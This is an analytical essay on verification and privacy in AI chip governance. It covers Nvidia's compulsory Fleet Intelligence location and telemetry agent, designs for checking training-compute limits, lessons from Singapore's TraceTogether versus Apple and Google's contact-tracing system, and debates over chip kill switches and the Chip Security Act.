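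The requirement partly answers Jacobs's criticism. When the tool was optional, a chip that never reported might have been smuggled, or it might have belonged to a company that didn't want the dashboard. If a neocloud has to enrol every GPU it buys, Nvidia can compare the GPUs that report with its sales records and ask about the rest. Nvidia says it will continue on-site checks, which could then focus on the GPUs that don't report. But this works only for chips that pass through a neocloud. Huang told the Senate that smuggling happens "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". The announcement does not cover a trader who buys servers through two intermediaries and never rents them out, because he is not a neocloud.

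Customers still install the agent themselves, so Nvidia cannot use it to monitor a chip whose owner doesn't install it. Owners who face the requirement have little room to decline, but all other owners are free to do so.

Nobody has reported a change to the read-only design. Nvidia says the agent does not modify the server's configuration, so a BIS auditor who found a GPU in the wrong country could not use the agent to turn the GPU off. Adding that ability would require new code on the customer's server, and customers who read the published source might notice it. After a bad report, though, Nvidia can still stop supplying a neocloud and BIS can still refuse it a licence, without sending a command to a chip.

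The agent's source code remains public, as far as anyone has reported. Nvidia also lets customers save a sample of the output to their own disk and read it before the agent sends anything to Nvidia. Customers can therefore check what the agent sends, though they can't learn from the agent what Nvidia's cloud service does with the data.

### What neoclouds have not been told

A neocloud can see its own results on the dashboard and download reports on its GPUs, including their current integrity status. The data behind those reports are stored in a cloud service that Nvidia manages. Nvidia also said in May that it would continuously collect anonymous fault data from all machines running the agent to predict failures. That statement doesn't cover which Nvidia employees can see a named customer's utilisation or location, or whether the sales team can.

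Nvidia gave no retention period in the May post or in its November announcement of the requirement. The dashboard shows historical graphs of power, temperature and errors, so the service must keep readings for some time. If it keeps location results for as long, Nvidia also has a record of where each neocloud's GPUs have been, which is not needed to audit where a GPU is today.

Published accounts differ on who would present the evidence in an audit. Nvidia says the tool enables customers to verify their products. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* likewise reports that neoclouds will have to provide additional location information for US government audits. But TechRadar writes that the requirement allows Nvidia to verify the chips during BIS inspections. A neocloud that downloads a report and hands it over knows exactly what the government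 received, but if Nvidia supplies the data directly, the neocloud may never find out whether BIS got a list of GPUs and countries or a year of utilisation graphs.

Huang testified to the Senate that no company could stop smuggling alone and that Nvidia was "firmly committed to sharing information" with the US government. He did not say whether this included data from Fleet Intelligence, or whether Nvidia would tell customers before sharing their data. Nvidia has also not given a start date for the requirement, according to TecnoAndroid.

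Nvidia could settle most of these questions by publishing its audit procedure. It could list the fields that BIS receives, set a date for deleting them, and promise to notify customers of any other disclosure. As policies, these promises could still be withdrawn, as Nvidia withdrew the choice to opt out. A neocloud would be better protected if its purchase contract included the same terms, because Nvidia could not change them without the neocloud's agreement.

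### A planned use or a change of purpose

Nvidia has a reasonable case that it put an existing tool to a use already under public discussion. Members of Congress proposed location checks for AI chips in May 2025, seven months before Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence software. Reuters described the software's location function and anti-smuggling purpose before Nvidia released it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports the account of Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill and worked with Nvidia on technical questions. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him they could do what the bill called for, but never put it in writing. Customers who followed the news had reason to expect that somebody would eventually want to use Fleet Intelligence for export enforcement.

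Customers who relied on Nvidia's descriptions had much less warning. Neither the December announcement nor the May post presents the tool as a way to enforce export rules. Someone might have installed it in May to find overheating GPUs, and within seven months Nvidia was requiring the same software for government audits. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* also contrasts the tool's marketing as a monitor of chip health with its use in locating chips. It quotes Nvidia's earlier response to lawmakers who wanted trackers in its hardware: "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products." That statement is still accurate, since customers install Fleet Intelligence themselves and know it is there, but it would not have led many of them to expect a compulsory location check.

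The claim that the location function was repurposed is weak, because its anti-smuggling purpose was public from the start. Nvidia failed to mention that purpose to customers, but this was poor disclosure more than a sign that the plan changed. The claim is stronger for the maintenance readings. Customers adopted those to keep their machines running, and foreign neoclouds must now use the tool that collects them because of a policy on smuggling. Nobody has reported that Nvidia or BIS uses utilisation or power data to enforce export rules.

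The remote-access rule gives them a reason to start. A neocloud's licence now depends on who rents its GPUs, which a location check cannot show. There is little settled practice for identifying those renters. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*, a cloud executive complained to the Financial Times that the government had issued a rule with "no guidance on execution". Nvidia is already collecting some of this information, if The Information's reporting is right. Faisal, citing that report, writes that neoclouds must give Nvidia lists of their customers, with the capacity each one needs, before it allocates them any chips. Nvidia declined to comment on the report. Utilisation readings would help to check those lists, for example by showing heavy work on machines that a neocloud had declared idle. The agent already sends these readings, so Nvidia would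 not have to change it.

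## Measuring training without seeing the work

A location check only has to measure how long a chip takes to answer. A limit on how much computation a developer may use to train an AI model is harder to verify, because the most direct evidence is the model, data and code, which the developer most wants to keep secret.

The now-defunct US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the individual additions and multiplications that a chip performs. To enforce a rule like this, a verifier (such as a regulator, or a rival state under a treaty) only has to learn whether a developer exceeded the threshold, not what the model can do or what data went into it.

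### What a minimal report contains

A minimal report would give the total number of operations, the number of chips in the cluster, and the start and end dates. The chips and dates are useful because they set a ceiling on the total:

operations ≤ number of chips × top speed of one chip × time

Nvidia's A100, an older data-centre chip, performs at most 312 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit number format that is common in AI training. In 90 days, 100,000 of them could perform at most 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations. If their owner reports 6 × 10²⁵, the figure is plausible and below a limit of 10²⁶, but the chips could have exceeded that limit, so the verifier needs some way to confirm the reported figure. With 40,000 chips, the maximum would be just under the limit, so the verifier would only have to count chips, as long as the owner trained in the 16-bit format.

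A competitor who saw even a minimal report would learn when a developer finished a large run and how large it was. If the rule is a simple limit, the verifier could instead receive only a yes or no on whether the run stayed within it.

A chip's raw counters reveal much more, and O'Gara and colleagues list what each one indicates. Counts of floating-point and integer arithmetic distinguish high-accuracy from high-speed calculation. The volume of data moving through memory reflects the model's weights and the batches of training data. Traffic between chips suggests that many chips are sharing one job, and traffic to the host computer can mean the developer is saving copies of the model. Someone who watched all of them for a month could learn a good deal about how the developer trains.

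Clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's circuits, show little more than how busy the chip is. O'Gara and colleagues cite a proposal to meter clock cycles alone, because they are fairly easy to track, relatively hard to falsify and a good proxy for the operations in a training run. But they also see advantages in recording several quantities, since an owner would have to falsify all of them consistently. The extra records would, however, reveal more about how the chip is used.

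### Signed counts from the chip

O'Gara and colleagues describe a method called compute accounting for reporting how much work chips have done. It applies attestation to a meter on the chip that counts clock cycles or another measure of activity. The owner cannot reset this meter, as they can today's counters. The verifier records each chip's public key before training starts. At the end of the run, it collects a signed reading from each chip and adds up the readings.

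By default, the verifier learns which chips took part and how much work each did. The signatures prove that the readings came from genuine chips, but not that the owner submitted readings from every chip. To detect missing readings, the verifier needs to know how the cluster is connected. Management software can show the whole cluster, but the owner might tamper with it. A network card or switch can detect only the devices directly attached to it, so the verifier would have to combine reports from many of them. The resulting map would reveal considerably more than the cluster's size.

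The meter also doesn't distinguish between kinds of work. If a cluster trains a model for two months and answers customers' questions for a third, its chips report a single total for the quarter. A verifier who wants only the training share has to find out what work the chips were doing and when. O'Gara and colleagues describe how signed measurements could also help classify the work, and how a developer could prove facts about its training data, such as whether it includes material relevant to building weapons. A verifier who doubted the totals could ask for either. O'Gara and colleagues say it is unclear whether a secure processor could classify work from the counters alone or would have to read the chip's memory, and they warn that wider access makes leaks more likely.

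The choice of parts affects how easily a vendor could expand what a chip reports. A trusted execution environment can run any program, so the vendor could do it with a firmware update. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a secure meter and a small cryptography module might be enough instead. If the designers wired that module to sign only that meter's reading, the vendor would need new silicon to report anything else.

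### Private checks in a neutral data centre

A rival state would have trouble confirming that a chip contains only the agreed meter. Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance*, published by Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative in July 2025, that nobody knows how to inspect an entire advanced chip without destroying it, or how to prove that two such chips are identical. They therefore propose using security features that some AI chips already have, or simple devices elsewhere in the data centre, such as on its network, rather than adding new circuits to the chips. Because these devices have a narrow purpose and can be made with older manufacturing methods, both sides could inspect them or build them together.

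The devices produce cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string calculated from a piece of data. It does not reveal the data, but it lets the owner prove later that a file is the original, and it prevents the owner from substituting another. The full procedure has five steps:

1. Both sides inspect the owner's data centre, and sensors then watch for tampering.
2. As a model trains, the hardware produces commitments to the data, code and results, and sends them to the verifier.
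3. The owner sends the originals, in encrypted form, to a second data centre. Both sides have inspected this one as well, and a neutral state or an international body runs it.
4. Machines in the neutral data centre confirm that the originals match the commitments and run the verifier's tests on them.
5. Both sides receive the results, and the machines delete the originals.

The verifier normally sees only the commitments and any sign of tampering. When it requests a check, it learns the test result. For a limit on training, the test could calculate the number of operations from the code and records and report only whether the total was below 10²⁶. The result can be precise because the machines examine the records instead of an indirect sign such as heat or power use.

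If an automated test gives an unclear answer, human assessors could examine selected material inside the facility and send out a single yes or no. But the assessors would remember what they saw, so Harack and colleagues consider barring them from working for governments or leading AI firms for several years afterwards. They think the most extreme option, having assessors live in isolated premises for years, would be unworkable in most cases.

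The neutral data centre would also be an exceptional target for spies, because it would process the secrets of rival states in one place. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that there is no publicly known robust solution to its security problems. They suggest each side might keep the right to wipe or even destroy the machines. They think a working system is possible within a few years of serious effort, but none exists today.

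### Hashes of everything that enters and leaves

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, develop the network version of this idea in more detail. Their commitments are hashes, fixed-length fingerprints that change if anyone alters the data. Every cable between the cluster and the outside world passes through a gateway, which calculates a hash for each group of packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The gateway also rewrites the parts of each packet's header that could carry a hidden message, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries as little information as possible.

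The owner needs to know that the gateway is not passing the owner's secrets to the verifier. A passive optical splitter on the verifier's cable gives the owner a copy of everything sent over it, so the owner can recalculate the hashes and confirm that the cable carries nothing else. When the gateway needs random numbers, both sides contribute to them and neither can control the result. The two sides therefore don't have to agree on a processor they both trust.

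By default, the verifier receives hashes and knows when each one arrived. It can't work backwards from a hash to the data. If it had a file that it suspected the owner of sending, it could hash the file and look for a match, but it would also have to guess exactly what else was in that group of packets.

On a challenge, the verifier picks some hashes and the owner sends the matching originals to a separate checking facility. The facility re-runs the declared work and tests whether it produces the same data. The verifier learns whether the records match but never sees them. It can also leave nearly all of them unopened, because a random sample is enough to expose widespread false reporting. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier challenges *k* of them, then:

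chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 challenges have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are. If only one in a million is false, the chance falls to about 0.3 per cent.

This design aims to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving the cluster rather than to count operations, so a developer could still do undeclared work and keep the results inside. Some results could also get out, because AI models do not always produce exactly the same output when re-run and the check has to tolerate small differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that in the worst case, in a cluster of 200,000 chips, this tolerance would leave room for about 40 megabits per second of hidden data. At that rate, a one-terabyte model could leave in under three days. More reproducible software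 would reduce the room for hidden data, and they point to recent progress on it. They have yet to test the design on real hardware, though they expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months.

Cankaya and colleagues suggest strengthening the check with further taps inside the cluster to capture the numbers passing between chips as they compute. The verifier would then have evidence of the calculation itself as well as of what went in and came out.

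| Design | What the verifier learns by default | What it learns on challenge | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed counts | Identity of each reporting chip and its total work | Further signed claims, such as the type of work | Chips that the owner leaves out |
| Neutral data centre | Commitments and signs of tampering | Results of the verifier's tests | Security of the facility |
| Hashes of traffic | Hashes and their arrival times | Whether sampled records match the declared work | Work whose results stay inside |

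### How much a power meter can rule out

A meter on the power cable seems like a simpler way to measure training. Every operation uses energy, the owner can't alter the reading through the chip's software, and a total in kilowatt-hours doesn't reveal the content of the work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested how well such readings limit how much computation an uncooperative owner could hide.

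The difficulty is that operations do not all cost the same energy. In simplified form:

total energy = operations × average energy per operation + overhead

The meter measures only total power, so a small amount of computation that uses a lot of energy per operation can produce the same reading as a large amount that uses little. Kimpson and colleagues measure this uncertainty with β, the largest amount of hidden computation that the power readings cannot rule out, divided by the most work the machine could have done in its declared number format. A β of 0.1 would mean that hidden work equal to a tenth of that maximum might have gone undetected.

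On A100 chips, β was 1.16 in the worst case. It can exceed 1 because chips run faster in some number formats than in the one the owner declared. The researchers deliberately made this estimate cautious by setting each unknown quantity to the value that would most help a cheat, and a real machine may be unable to reach all those values at once. But when they tried to hide work in practice, they still achieved a β of at least 0.41. With the tightest restrictions they considered, which included letting the verifier re-run the declared work under observed conditions, β fell to 0.059.

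If the fractions hold for a whole cluster, a β of 1.16 means that the verifier cannot rule out another 2.8 × 10²⁶ operations on the 100,000 A100s in the earlier example. That is nearly three times the limit, so the reading is almost useless for enforcing it. With a β of 0.059, the hidden work could be at most about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Together with the reported 6 × 10²⁵, the total would be at most about 7.4 × 10²⁵, which is below the limit, so the verifier can conclude that the owner complied.

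Both results assume a perfect meter and that the declared work took place, which the verifier would have to confirm separately. Even so, they show that a verifier with only an energy total learns very little about the developer's work but can't prove much about whether the developer stayed within the limit. To prove much more, it has to re-run the work, which requires the code, model and data that the limit was meant to leave private.

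### When a meter also identifies the work

A verifier could instead ask for more detailed power readings. Kimpson and colleagues needed only the total energy used over a period, but a fast sensor also records how the power rises and falls. That pattern depends on what the chip is doing. Harack and colleagues cite work showing that readings taken 1,000 times a second can leak data from an AI model even when the chip encrypts its work. Aggregated readings do not carry the same danger, they say, though these can still help show what type of work is running.

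Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a clamp-on sensor to measure the supply current of one Nvidia H200 about 200,000 times a second. He recorded the chip while it was idle and while it was running a trained model, then built a detector that flags anything unlike those recordings. The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods that contained training, including training he disguised in five ways. In a continuous test it caught all 188 hidden episodes, usually within seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. These results come from a single chip and a small model, and nobody tried to adapt the disguises to the detector.

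The method also depends on recordings that contain only permitted work. If the owner secretly trains a model while the verifier is recording, the detector can learn to accept training and later miss it. The verifier may therefore want supervised access to the chips at the start, and perhaps again later to test the detector with known training.

Other detectors learn from examples of training and do not need recordings from the owner's chips. Kimpson cites two 2026 studies that identified training with 97 and 98 per cent accuracy, the first from supply current and the second from the chips' own telemetry. Detection fell to 48 per cent in the first study and 43 per cent in the second against some unfamiliar disguises, so these detectors would work best on owners who do not disguise their training.

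In Kimpson's test the verifier controls the sensor. A verifier with that control can keep the full recording and later run a new classifier on it to learn something else, and the owner would see no change in the equipment or in the data leaving the building. A sensor that added up the energy internally and sent out one number a day would prevent this. The owner could inspect the sensor before installation and use a splitter like the one in the hash design to check what it sends. But the verifier would lose the detail that made Kimpson's detector so effective, and would again have only a total, which rules out very little.

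### How far private checks relieve the conflict

With hashing and a separate checking facility, a machine can examine the work without the verifier seeing it. This is a much better compromise than asking developers to choose between reporting a vague energy total and handing over their code. The re-run that Kimpson and colleagues needed to lower β could take place inside such a facility, and the verifier would get most of the benefit of full access while receiving only the result.

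It does not make the system narrow, however, because a facility that holds the full records can run almost any test that someone can write. Harack and colleagues count this as an advantage, since a single system could demonstrate compliance with global rules, regional rules such as European Union law, and domestic law. A facility built to check a limit of 10²⁶ operations could later check what a model had learned or which customers it had served. The list of permitted tests keeps the facility to its purpose, and the parties can change that list without new hardware.

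A new test would at least be hard to add in secret, because both sides can review the code before it runs. But the verifier hides part of the code so that developers cannot prepare for it, and a hidden test could measure something outside the agreement. Harack and colleagues propose checks on whether the verifier's tests do what the verifier claims, but accept that these checks may never be perfect. The parties to their agreements are also states, not companies, so if two governments agreed on a new test, the developer of the tested model might have no say.

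The stored records could also be used for purposes beyond the original one. Cankaya and colleagues expect the owner to keep all the hashed data for as long as the agreement requires, so a government could apply a new rule to work that a company did years earlier. A domestic court could also bypass the facility and order the company to hand over the original data. If the court also had the hashes, it could tell whether the company had altered anything. Deleting the records after a few months would reduce this risk but give the verifier less time to challenge them.

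None of the three designs is in operation, but Fleet Intelligence already gives Nvidia utilisation and power readings. For a government that wanted to enforce a training limit next year, asking for those readings would be much easier than building a neutral data centre.

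## Two contact-tracing designs tested by police requests

AI chip features are too new to show how often governments ask for data collected for another purpose. COVID-19 contact-tracing apps have a longer record, and they followed two designs. Singapore's TraceTogether let the government identify a user's contacts, and ministers promised to use that information only to trace infections. Apple and Google built a system that warned people they had been near an infected person without giving any authority a list of contacts.

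### What TraceTogether recorded

Singapore launched the app on 20 March 2020. According to Smart Nation's government factsheet, *Launch of New App for Contact Tracing* (2020), it used short-range Bluetooth to detect other phones running the app. Each phone kept an encrypted record of these encounters for 21 days, which the government later extended to 25. The government learned whom a user had met only when the user sent in the record, usually after a positive test.

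Bay, Kek and colleagues (2020), in *BlueTrace*, the government engineers' account of the design, describe how it worked:

1. When a user registers, a government server creates a random user number and stores it with the person's phone number.
2. The server encrypts the user number into temporary IDs and sends the phone a batch of them. Each is valid for about 15 minutes.
3. Two phones that meet exchange their current IDs. Both store the other's ID, with the time and the signal strength, which gives a rough idea of distance.
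4. If a user tests positive and uploads the record, the health authority decrypts the IDs and looks up the phone numbers.

Only the health authority had the decryption key. A stranger who recorded the Bluetooth signals would see IDs that kept changing, and even the phone's owner could not tell whose IDs the phone had stored. The app did not record location. At launch, the only personal detail the system held was the user's phone number, but by June the government had updated the app to also register each user's national identity number.

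### A promise with no law behind it

Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of the Singapore government's digital programme, told Parliament on 5 June 2020, "This data is only used for contact tracing" (*TraceTogether Programme*). But section 20 of Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code lets police order anyone with access to computer data to produce a copy. Asia Law Network's *Why is everyone suddenly buzzing about TraceTogether?* quotes the section as requiring only that an officer consider the data "necessary or desirable" for an investigation.

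According to the Singaporean news site Mothership (2021), a member of the public asked Balakrishnan at the end of October whether he was sure that the code did not apply, even in a murder case. His staff found that it did apply, and that the police had already requested TraceTogether data once. The cabinet discussed for weeks whether to exempt the data, and the public assurance was not corrected during that time. An MP then submitted a parliamentary question. In *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, Desmond Tan (2021), a junior home affairs minister, confirmed on 4 January 2021 that police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. The following day, in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*, Balakrishnan (2021) said, "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier."

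The police request concerned a murder in May 2020. Tan (2021), in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, said that the suspect had not installed the app, so the police obtained no useful data. That was a likely result so early in the pandemic. Both people in an encounter need the app for it to record anything, so if users are spread evenly through the population:

share of encounters recorded = (share of people using the app)²

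In early June, about 1.5 million people had downloaded TraceTogether. That was roughly 26 per cent of the population and would have captured about 7 per cent of encounters. By January 2021, participation had reached 78 per cent, enough to capture about 61 per cent of encounters. This growth made the app more useful to both contact tracers and the police.

The government had published the app's code, and the engineers had explained in their paper that the health authority held the decryption key. But neither the code nor the paper showed which other agencies had a legal right to the results.

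### What the new law allowed

Singh, the leader of the opposition, asked which investigations might use the data (*Clarification by Minister for Foreign Affairs (TraceTogether)*, 2021). The home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, said police would largely restrict themselves to very serious offences, but acknowledged that this limit was not in legislation. Three days later, in a statement on the digital ministry's website, the government admitted its error and promised a law (MDDI, *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions*, 2021).

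Singapore's *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (2021) barred police from demanding or seizing contact-tracing data that identified anyone, except to investigate or prosecute offences in seven serious categories, including killings, terrorism, kidnapping and rape. The limits also covered data that agencies had already collected. The bill overrode any other law that might require disclosure and allowed people to refuse an improper order. An official who misused the data could face a fine of up to 20,000 Singapore dollars, up to two years in prison, or both.

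The law gave police less access than they had before, but more than the public had been led to expect in June. Some MPs wanted to add molestation and offences against vulnerable people to the list. Tan agreed that the data would help solve such crimes but declined to add them. Ministers could not add offences by order, so any later expansion would have to go through Parliament. That could happen quickly, since Parliament debated this bill the day after its introduction and passed it under an urgent procedure.

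In the month after the disclosure, 350 people asked the government to delete their data and 390,000 joined TraceTogether, according to figures from Balakrishnan reported by Mothership (2021). Those figures would not include anyone who switched the app off without requesting deletion. Shanmugam (2022) said in *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data* that, as of April 2022, the police had made no further requests. TraceTogether is therefore good evidence that an official promise can conflict with existing law without ministers noticing, but not that police use was widespread.

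### Matching on the phone

Apple and Google's system also relied on phones exchanging temporary IDs over Bluetooth, but each phone made its own IDs instead of getting them from a central server. Google's *Exposure Notification Cryptography Specification* describes how a phone calculates its IDs from a random key and the time. The phone makes a new key each day, and the ID changes about every 15 minutes, according to Google's *Exposure Notification Bluetooth Specification*. Nearby phones store the IDs they receive, and no master key can decrypt them.

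A user who tests positive can choose to upload their recent daily keys to a server run for the health authority. Other phones download these keys at least once a day, according to AppleInsider's *Apple and Google evolve Exposure Notification to boost privacy, enhance encryption*. Each phone uses them to recalculate the infected person's IDs and checks whether it has stored any of those IDs. If it finds a match, it warns its owner. The health authority does not receive the match, so it does not learn whom the infected person met.

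Police with a single phone would have found a list of random IDs. According to InfoQ (2020), linking such an ID to a phone is not computationally feasible without the daily key that produced it. If police had two phones and could extract their stored data, though, they could use the keys from one to look for its IDs on the other, which might show that the phones had been close together. That would help confirm a suspected meeting, but it would not identify unknown witnesses.

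| Police request | TraceTogether | Apple and Google's system |
|---|---|---|
| One person's phone | Encrypted IDs that the government can link to named users | Random IDs that no authority can link to names |
| Two people's phones | Named contacts of both people | Possible evidence that the phones were close together |
| Health authority's tracing records | Registration details, plus contacts uploaded by infected users | Uploaded daily keys, but no list of contacts |
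| Location history | None from the app | None |

TraceTogether also stored its encounter records on users' phones. Those records were so much more useful to police only because the government held the key. Singapore issued a small wearable token with no internet connection as well. MDDI's *Factsheet* (2020) said that nobody could take data from the token unless the user physically handed it to contact tracers, but police with a legal order could also require the user to hand over the token.

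The last row of the table needs a qualification, because Singapore also ran a separate check-in system, SafeEntry, that recorded which premises people entered. TraceTogether never collected locations, but police who obtained both sets of records could have worked out where many encounters took place. The new law covered both systems.

### What health authorities gave up

A warning on a phone is less useful to a health authority than a list of names. Bay and colleagues rejected automatic warnings because they wanted trained people to judge each case. A short meeting in a badly ventilated room may be riskier than a longer one outdoors, and Bluetooth cannot distinguish them, but a contact tracer can ask where people met. Tracers may also want to follow the contacts of a contact before knowing whether the first contact has the virus, which requires knowing who these people are.

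Singapore reported large gains from having that information. MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021) says that TraceTogether and other digital tools cut the average contact-tracing time from four days to less than a day and a half. This is the government's own figure, and it does not separate the app's contribution from SafeEntry's. Still, a system that never shows officials a contact list cannot speed up their work this way.

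The two designs also operated under different conditions. TraceTogether served one small country with broad police powers and, eventually, very high participation. Apple and Google offered their system to health authorities in many countries with different laws. An app like TraceTogether might never have caused a dispute in a country that had exempted its data from police orders from the start. So the Singaporean case cannot show how much more often police would request data under one design than the other. The difference in what a request could obtain is much more certain, because it follows from how the systems work.

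### Rules set by Apple and Google

Apple and Google's design limited the data governments could get through the system, without any government having to pass a law. Google's *COVID-19 Exposure Notification Using Bluetooth Low Energy* says the system does not collect or use location data, does not identify infected people to either company, and is only for public health authorities managing the pandemic. A health authority that wanted names or locations had to get them some other way.

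Apple's control over the iPhone had already limited TraceTogether. The phone's operating system suspended the app's Bluetooth scanning in the background, and Balakrishnan told Parliament in June 2020 that repeated talks with Apple had not found a satisfactory solution. Singapore developed its token partly for this reason. That month, a CNN presenter said Singapore had dropped a plan to use Apple and Google's system because it was unsuited to local conditions, according to the foreign ministry's transcript, *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Skype Interview with CNN's First Move* (2020).

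Apple and Google's control was an advantage for users worried about the police. But the companies were not accountable to voters, and they could have changed the rules in a later version of their software. The restriction to health authorities was also a promise about use, like Singapore's. Having no contact list protected users more, because neither company could hand one over, even under a court order.

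### What was left to delete

Singapore wound TraceTogether down in stages. In February 2023 the government announced that it had stopped requiring infected people to submit their data and had deleted the identifiable records on the health ministry's servers, as Mothership (2023) reported. It kept registration details in case a new variant required a quick restart. The law let a minister decide when the system was no longer needed instead of fixing an end date, and he chose 5 January 2024. By 1 February the government had deleted the registration details and the remaining contact-tracing data and dismantled the servers, according to MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024).

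It made one exception for the TraceTogether data from the May 2020 murder case, which the police will keep indefinitely because someone may challenge the conviction or sentence many years later. This is a sensible reason to preserve evidence, but Balakrishnan told Parliament in 2021 that police data would be deleted after the criminal and court proceedings ended. It is also unclear what the police have kept, since Tan had said that they obtained nothing useful. The bill's deletion rule applied to the tracing system and copies that agencies used for tracing, so it did not clearly cover a copy in a police file.

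The public has to take the government's word for the rest. Techgoondu's *Contact tracing data deleted in Singapore but audit will add transparency* (2024) argued for an audit and pointed out that deleting data from a server is more complicated than dragging a file to the bin.

A health authority that shuts down an app using Apple and Google's system has no national contact list to delete. Once it stops distributing infected users' keys, phones have nothing new to match. The uploaded keys contain no names, and users can erase the records on their own phones. But the matching software is part of the phone's operating system, so only Apple and Google can remove it.

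### What carries over to chips

Not collecting data is a more durable safeguard than promising to limit its use, because the promise lasts only as long as the law behind it. Nvidia could promise to use Fleet Intelligence's utilisation and power readings only for maintenance, but it could not promise to refuse a lawful order for them from a US court or agency. If a neocloud's agent never sent the readings, Nvidia would have none to hand over.

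Not collecting data protects past activity better than future activity, because an update can expand what a system collects but cannot recover what it never recorded. Singapore added identity numbers to TraceTogether through an app update, and Nvidia could likewise expand what its agent collects. Deleting data quickly gives some of the same protection. Phones deleted TraceTogether records after 25 days, so police could not normally have used an order in January 2021 to obtain records of encounters from the previous summer.

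Apple and Google's design is harder to copy than this suggests. It works because the person warned is also the one who benefits, so the result can stay on the phone. An export regulator needs to see the result because the chip's owner may be lying. The regulator also has to match each chip's reply with a sale, which random IDs would prevent.

Chip owners are also in a different position from phone users. A Singaporean could leave the token at home, but a neocloud that refuses Nvidia's software may lose its supply of chips. The neocloud does have a better chance than an app user of negotiating limits on its data. The police cases offer no evidence about a vendor's power to stop a machine, because a police order could reveal whom a TraceTogether user had met but could not disable the user's phone.

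## Nvidia's pledge and the Chip Security Act on remote shutdown

A remote shutdown function in an AI chip, also called a kill switch, would let someone disable a machine that another company had bought. The simplest way to prevent misuse is to leave the function out, and Nvidia says it has. The Chip Security Act, a US bill to detect smuggled chips, also does not require a kill switch. But Nvidia can change what its chips do after the sale by signing new firmware, so neither the pledge nor the bill guarantees that its chips can never be shut down remotely.

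### Nvidia's case against kill switches

In August 2025, Nvidia published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* in response to proposals for built-in controls that could disable chips without the user's knowledge or consent.

Nvidia's main argument is that safe systems have several layers of protection so that no single flaw can bring down the whole, and a kill switch would be such a flaw. An attacker who learned to operate it could disable every chip that had one, including those in hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. Owners could not remove the switch because it would be built into the silicon. Nvidia contrasts the joint effort by governments and industry to eliminate Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that researchers discovered, with a mandate that would oblige companies to create a weakness on purpose. Nvidia also cites the Clipper chip, in which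 researchers found serious flaws. The existence of government access alone made users doubt that chip's security.

Nvidia also says that kill switches would "fracture trust in U.S. technology". Some proponents compare them to the phone features that find or erase a lost handset. Nvidia replies that those features are optional and the phone's owner controls them. It compares a hardwired kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a car it has sold. It does not object to diagnostic, monitoring or repair software that runs with the user's consent.

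The security argument is convincing against a secret switch in every chip, but weaker against a control that the vendor discloses and fits only to certain data-centre chips, because owners could at least plan for it. Nvidia doesn't mention that it already has a single point of control, its firmware signing key. A thief with that key could sign code that disables chips, but would still have to get the code onto each one. A kill switch would remove that step, so leaving it out does reduce the danger.

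The distinction between hardware and user-controlled software has become harder to apply since November 2026, when Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds.

### Questions from China

In mid-2025 Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia issued its statement in response. Transformer reports that the American proposals to track exported chips seemed to have fuelled the Chinese concerns. It gives no evidence that Nvidia's chips contained a kill switch or a back door, and points out that checking a chip's location by signal delay requires neither. But for Nvidia, fear of tracking and fear of back doors were the same commercial problem, because both could lead foreign customers to stop trusting its products.

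The episode shows that a buyer's government can react to a feature before anyone has shown it exists. It is weaker evidence of how ordinary customers would react. China wants to depend less on foreign chips and, according to Transformer, reportedly plans to triple its AI chip production, so its officials had other reasons to raise doubts about Nvidia. Transformer also expects Chinese demand for smuggled Nvidia chips to continue, which suggests that many buyers there still want them despite official suspicion.

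### What the Chip Security Act would require

Representative Bill Huizenga and Senator Tom Cotton, both Republicans, introduced the *Chip Security Act* in May 2025. The original House text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. Export licence holders would have to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to a different user, or had been tampered with.

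The same text ordered a study within a year of further mechanisms, including workload verification (checks on what a chip is computing) and "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. Its goals included any national security or foreign policy objective that the Secretary of Commerce considered appropriate. If the Secretary judged any of the mechanisms appropriate, the Secretary would have to require them within two years. The 2025 bill therefore began with location checks but let the Commerce Department later require workload monitoring and remote shutdown without another vote in Congress.

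Huizenga's later version, the *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), is narrower. He offered it as an addition to the House's annual defence bill, in a text dated 28 June 2026. Commerce would have a year to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted an exported chip to a destination of concern. Companies could meet the requirement in several ways:

- regular audits or inventories at the approved site
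- regular statements that every chip is accounted for, from an American company or another that Commerce considers reliable, if it keeps secure control of the chips
- location checks by signal delay, using software or firmware
- any other method that gives the Secretary significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

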